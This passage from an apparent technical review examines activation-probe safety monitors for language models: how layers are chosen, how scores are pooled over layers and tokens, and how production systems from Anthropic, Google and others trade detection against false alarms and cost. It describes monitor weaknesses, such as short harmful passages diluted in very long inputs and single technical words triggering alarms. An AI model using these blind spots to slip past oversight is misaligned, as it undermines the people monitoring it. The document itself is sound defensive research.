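A comparison with the "best layer" is fair only if the researchers chose that layer without looking at the test results. Suppose that 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.94. With 100 harmful and 100 benign test inputs, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.018. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 32 measurements will exceed the true value by about 0.036 on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the excess is still about 0.011, almost as large as the gain from stacking in Geometry-Lite.

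*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much choosing a layer on test data inflates its score in networks that analyse brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the score by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of the comparisons, a middle layer beat the network's final output when chosen on test data but fell behind it when chosen on validation data.

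The bias from choosing among layers can be much smaller if neighbouring layers perform alike. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 on the paper's correlation measure. Nine of 12 language models scored lower in the final test than in validation, but the average absolute gap was only 4.3%. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports negligible bias in two language models, but the selection procedure it describes searches over the number of directions within the activations, so the result is weak evidence about choosing among layers.

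Sim and Park chose the best layer using only training data, so luck on the test set doesn't inflate their single-layer results. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) also chose layers on the training set, using cross-validation, and found that the best layer depends on the behaviour and the data.

A layer chosen by sound validation can still fail on other kinds of data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), ordinary validation selected layers 4 and 5 for two probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. These probes were weak or close to chance on most evaluations. For the main results, the researchers used a separate role-play dataset to choose layers 22 and 36. Validation data should therefore include kinds of input that the training data lacks.

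### The missing comparison of mean and maximum

None of these experiments on language models shows whether the mean or the maximum of the same per-layer probe scores makes the better alarm, which is the most basic question about pooling. *Evaluation without Generation* compares a plain average with learned weights, but it uses image generators and doesn't test a maximum. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare averages with joint probes that also read more tokens. Geometry-Lite includes a maximum and a total, but feeds both into one classifier.

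Meyoyan and Del Corro tried both the mean and the maximum in direct pooling and chose between them using validation data. Even a full comparison of the two would not settle the matter, because they take the maximum across layers for each activation separately. The pooled list can therefore contain one number from layer 3 and the next from layer 20, and the largest activation isn't necessarily the most suspicious.

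Sim and Park found that unsafe prompts tend to stay on the unsafe side through many layers, which suggests that the mean would do at least as well as the maximum on ordinary harmful prompts. The difference would probably be small because the layers are strongly correlated. The maximum could do better against an attack that affects only one or two layers.

A developer can use stored per-layer scores to compare single-layer and combined probes without running the language model again. The test should include the best single layer, the mean, the maximum and a stack, with each threshold set on the same benign calibration inputs. It should also include at least one type of attack that the developer didn't use to train the probes or choose the layer.

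## Monitors in production and pooling over long texts

Developers' reports on production monitors deal mainly with pooling over tokens. One input can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a short harmful request in a long document is a sparse signal. It appears in a small fraction of the tokens, much as other sparse signals appear in only a few layers or heads.

### Short requests in long inputs

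Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 prompts and no very long inputs. They then tested the probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens, mostly harmless code. The simplest probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens:

$$f = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ the list of weights. This probe missed 13.7% of the attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long inputs.

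Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens raises each token's score by 2 standard deviations, and the scores are independent. In a 500-token prompt, the passage raises the average score by 0.2, which is 4.5 times the standard deviation of that average. In a 900,000-token input, it raises the average by about 0.0001, a tenth of the average's standard deviation. A separate threshold for long inputs would hardly help, because at a 1% false-positive rate the average would detect only 1.3% of such passages.

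An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.9% of the long attacks. For the 50 harmful tokens to receive half the total weight, each would need about 18,000 times the weight of a typical token.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic ran into the same problem in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, where they trained one kind of probe and pooled its token scores in two ways. With a plain mean, the probe did worse than the smallest language model they trained as a classifier, which needs about 0.6% of the monitored model's computation. With a moving average followed by a maximum, it did better than a classifier that needs 2%. Because only the pooling rule differed, the comparison isolates its effect unusually well.

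### Averaging over a short window first

Kramár and colleagues first replaced the average with a hard maximum. Their MultiMax probe has several scorers, each with its own weights $v_h$, and adds up the highest score that each one finds anywhere in the text:

$$f = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\; v_h\cdot y_j ,$$

where $y_j$ is the activation after a small neural network has processed it.

The design they selected, the "max of rolling means", averages over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum. For the window ending at token $t$, it computes

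$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ its learned weight. The result is the highest $\bar v_t$ in the text.

| Pooling over tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
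| Hard maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Hard maximum, 20 scorers | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

In the worked example, averaging ten independent scores raises the passage's shift from 2 standard deviations to 6.3. At a 1% false-positive rate, a maximum over 900,000 positions needs a threshold of about 5.6 standard deviations. The maximum of the window averages detects over 99% of the passages, while the maximum of single tokens detects about 2%. In Google's data even the hard maximum found nearly all the attacks, so real harmful tokens must stand out more than those in the example.

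The hard maximum's false alarms come partly from how the threshold was chosen. Kramár and colleagues set every threshold on validation data without long prompts, but the maximum token score tends to rise with the number of tokens. If token scores were independent and followed a bell curve, a threshold that caused false alarms on 1% of 1,000-token prompts would cause them on almost every 900,000-token prompt.

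The last row of the table shows that a weighted average can also work if its training includes long inputs, though this made training 22 times as expensive. When the training and test texts were alike, the maximum had no advantage. On nine public datasets, the attention-weighted average had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the max of rolling means.

Results from the company Reflection AI support the explanation based on thresholds. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained probes on whole sessions with AI agents, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. They set thresholds by the share of benign sessions with any false alarm, because a single false alarm is enough to interrupt the user's work. Their preferred probe has a small recurrent network that updates a memory at each token. One alternative scores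 each token separately and takes the highest score.

At a setting meant to flag 5% of difficult benign sessions, the recurrent probe detected 94.1% of harmful sessions and the plain maximum detected 92.7%. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, they raised false alarms on 0.56% and 0.65% respectively. The recurrent probe had fewer false alarms on sessions longer than 128,000 tokens. It was also better at finding the harmful part of a session, detecting 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 83.3% for the plain maximum. For a single decision per session, though, a maximum works nearly as well if the developer trains and calibrates it on sessions of realistic length.

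### A sum over layers and a maximum over tokens

Anthropic's first system for blocking dangerous requests, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models as monitors. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this monitoring with a linear probe that reads every layer.

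This is a joint linear probe, applied at each token. Multiplying the joined activations by weights gives the same result as scoring each layer separately and adding up the scores:

$$z_t = b + \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\cdot \phi_t^{(\ell)},$$

where $\phi_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation of layer $\ell$ at token $t$. The pooling rule across layers is therefore a sum, with weights that training sets for all layers together.

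The system reacts as soon as the score crosses the threshold at any token, so in effect it uses the maximum score over the text. To keep one odd token from triggering it, the researchers average the score over 16 tokens during training. In use, they switch to a moving average, which requires storing only one number. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, although most of the text in a harmful exchange may be harmless. The training method therefore gives the most weight to errors at the highest-scoring tokens. The probe can then give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange without a large penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident alarm on a benign exchange.

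The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of the successful attempts, and probes on fewer layers did worse. This is the best evidence from a developer for reading many layers, and more favourable than most research results on joint probes.

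When the probe's score crosses its threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second stage, a fine-tuned version of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum of both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

The probe's scores were less correlated with this classifier's scores than two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with this classifier therefore adds more independent evidence than combining the two language-model classifiers.

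In a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the complete system refused 0.05%. At these rates, a service with a million exchanges a day would send about 55,000 to the second stage and refuse 500. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so it isn't quite a false-positive rate.

The paper compares this with the original system's 0.38%, but that comparison exaggerates the improvement. Anthropic's later version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main improvement was to reduce computation to 3.5% of the older design's.

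Its advantage in security is also uncertain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 weaknesses on average, but testers would find one or none about 12% of the time.

### When one technical word sets off the alarm

Taking the maximum can also cause a false alarm when a single word in a harmless text scores high. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* gives the example of a novelist who asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too much like a real disease. Anthropic's probe design misclassified the question because of such words, even with smoothing over 16 tokens.

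The study scored monitors with its log-scale AUROC, on which random guessing gets about 2%. On Llama 3.1, an adapted version of Google's max of rolling means scored 93.4% when the benign texts were ordinary chats, but only 19.6% when they were conversations about biology.

The proposed remedy is to average the $K = 8$ highest-scoring windows during training instead of concentrating on the highest:

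$$z = \frac1K \sum_{t\in \text{top } K} \bar z_t ,$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average score of the 16 tokens ending at $t$. An extra penalty discourages uneven scores among the suspicious parts of benign texts. The new probe reached 96.0% against ordinary chats and 68.3% on the biology conversations.

A single extreme token can fill all eight places in the average, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens and the token raises 16 windows at once. Averaging the top eight windows still raised the mean score on the two biology tests from 65.4% to 78.8%, and the penalty raised it to 82.2%. Using 16 windows worked less well than using eight, because weak or irrelevant windows diluted the evidence.

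At a 1% false-positive rate, the reported gain in detection over Anthropic's design is 35.55%. This probably means percentage points, since the 16.80% gain also reported is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%. In the more general tests, where texts averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the log-scale AUROC improved by only 0.3 to 1.1 points.

Technical words remain a problem. The researchers wrote 448 clearly innocent prompts around 64 alarming biological terms, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on this test. The new probe beat Anthropic's design by 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama 3.1 and 2.7 on Qwen3. It still has trouble with long professional discussions, where requiring more evidence can't help because the misleading technical terms appear throughout.

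### A first alarm with a generous threshold

When a monitor has a second stage, the first stage's misses matter more than its false alarms. A harmless biology question that the first stage flags only gets one more check, but a harmful request that it passes never reaches the second stage. The first stage should therefore use a pooling rule that responds to many kinds of signal, even if it produces more false alarms. For long texts, this favours taking the maximum across short windows and rules out a plain mean.

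The same argument applies to components. In the earlier example with 100 independent components, a mean and a maximum shared a 1% false-positive budget. With a budget of 5.5%, Anthropic's escalation rate, each rule gets 2.75%. Detection of a strong signal in one component then rises from 86% to 94%, and the mean's detection of a faint, diffuse signal rises from 40% to 66%. Running both rules is therefore more attractive in a first stage than in an alarm that blocks users directly.

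The benefit depends on how the system handles the highest scores. Kramár and colleagues' system uses two thresholds, passing inputs that score below the lower one, flagging those above the upper one, and sending only those in between to a language model. If one technical word causes an extreme score, the system can therefore flag the input without the language model checking it. Anthropic's system sends every high-scoring input to the second stage, so it can better tolerate a probe that reacts to single words.

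Google's combination of probe and language model had a lower error rate than either alone, although the uncertainty was large. The share of inputs sent to the language model is 8% in the paper's main text but about 3% in an appendix. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found that two stages could do slightly better than the stronger classifier alone. They suggest that the two classifiers make different mistakes, so a first stage with a low threshold removes many more false alarms than real detections. That result comes from a fixed set of test inputs and may not hold against people who adapt to the monitor.

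### What reading many components costs

The average cost of checking a benign input in two stages is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2 ,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the stages and $f$ is the share of benign inputs that reach the second. Anthropic's earlier two-stage system used a language model about a third the size of the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. Its cost was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times that of running the second stage on everything. With a probe that costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5%, the cost is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

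The probe's arithmetic is negligible even if it reads every layer. With 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a language model with 4 billion parameters.

Getting the activations out of the model can cost much more. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, an open-source library for running probes on live traffic, estimates the delay per generated token as

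$$\Delta \approx \sum_{e} m_e\,(t_c + t_{p,e}),$$

where $m_e$ is the number of layer-and-token pairs that probe $e$ reads, $t_c$ the time to copy one activation and $t_{p,e}$ the time to score it. If copying and scoring take 0.1 milliseconds together, reading one layer adds 0.1 milliseconds per token and reading 32 layers adds 3.2.

This delay applies to probes that can stop the model before its next token. Undercurrent can also run probes in the background, where they don't slow the response but may react too late to block it. If a background probe falls behind, the library by default discards the oldest waiting activations. Losing a few activations barely changes a mean score, but it may remove the one high score that a maximum would have picked up.

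Alfano and colleagues measured how much a probe on a single layer slows a model when the system holds back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same four graphics processors as the model reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but the system then used five processors instead of four, so output per processor was about 20% lower than without monitoring.

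Training a probe requires much more storage than using it. At two bytes per number, a layer with 4,096 activations takes about 8 gigabytes for a million tokens, and 32 such layers take 262 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when a probe reads one layer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose probe reads all layers, found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to move them in and out of storage.

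The monitor can discard the activations once it has the scores. A moving average, a maximum and even an attention-weighted average need only a few running totals, however long the text is. An operator who wants to test other rules for combining components later can keep one pooled score per component. For 1,024 heads at four bytes each, that takes about 4 kilobytes per text, or 4 gigabytes for a million texts.

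### Comparisons that developers have not published

None of these reports compares rules for pooling over layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues vary the number of layers, but they always join the activations and train one set of weights on them. They don't compare this with the mean or maximum of separate layer scores. Kramár and colleagues, who read a single layer, list the lack of a comparison with an all-layer probe as a limitation. Alfano and colleagues test three layers, one at a time.

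The segment-level study also joins all layers throughout, but it compares which activations to read from them. For chemical weapons, reading the output of each layer's multilayer perceptron beat reading the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 points of log-scale AUROC, possibly because neighbouring layers' residual streams overlap, whereas a perceptron's output is new at each layer. If so, which activations a monitor reads may matter as much as how it pools the results.

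The reports also don't give a detection rate on real traffic. Anthropic can count how many exchanges its system escalated and refused in December 2025, but not how many harmful ones it missed. All the published detection rates come from attacks that researchers, testers or other models wrote, or from sessions that a language model labelled.
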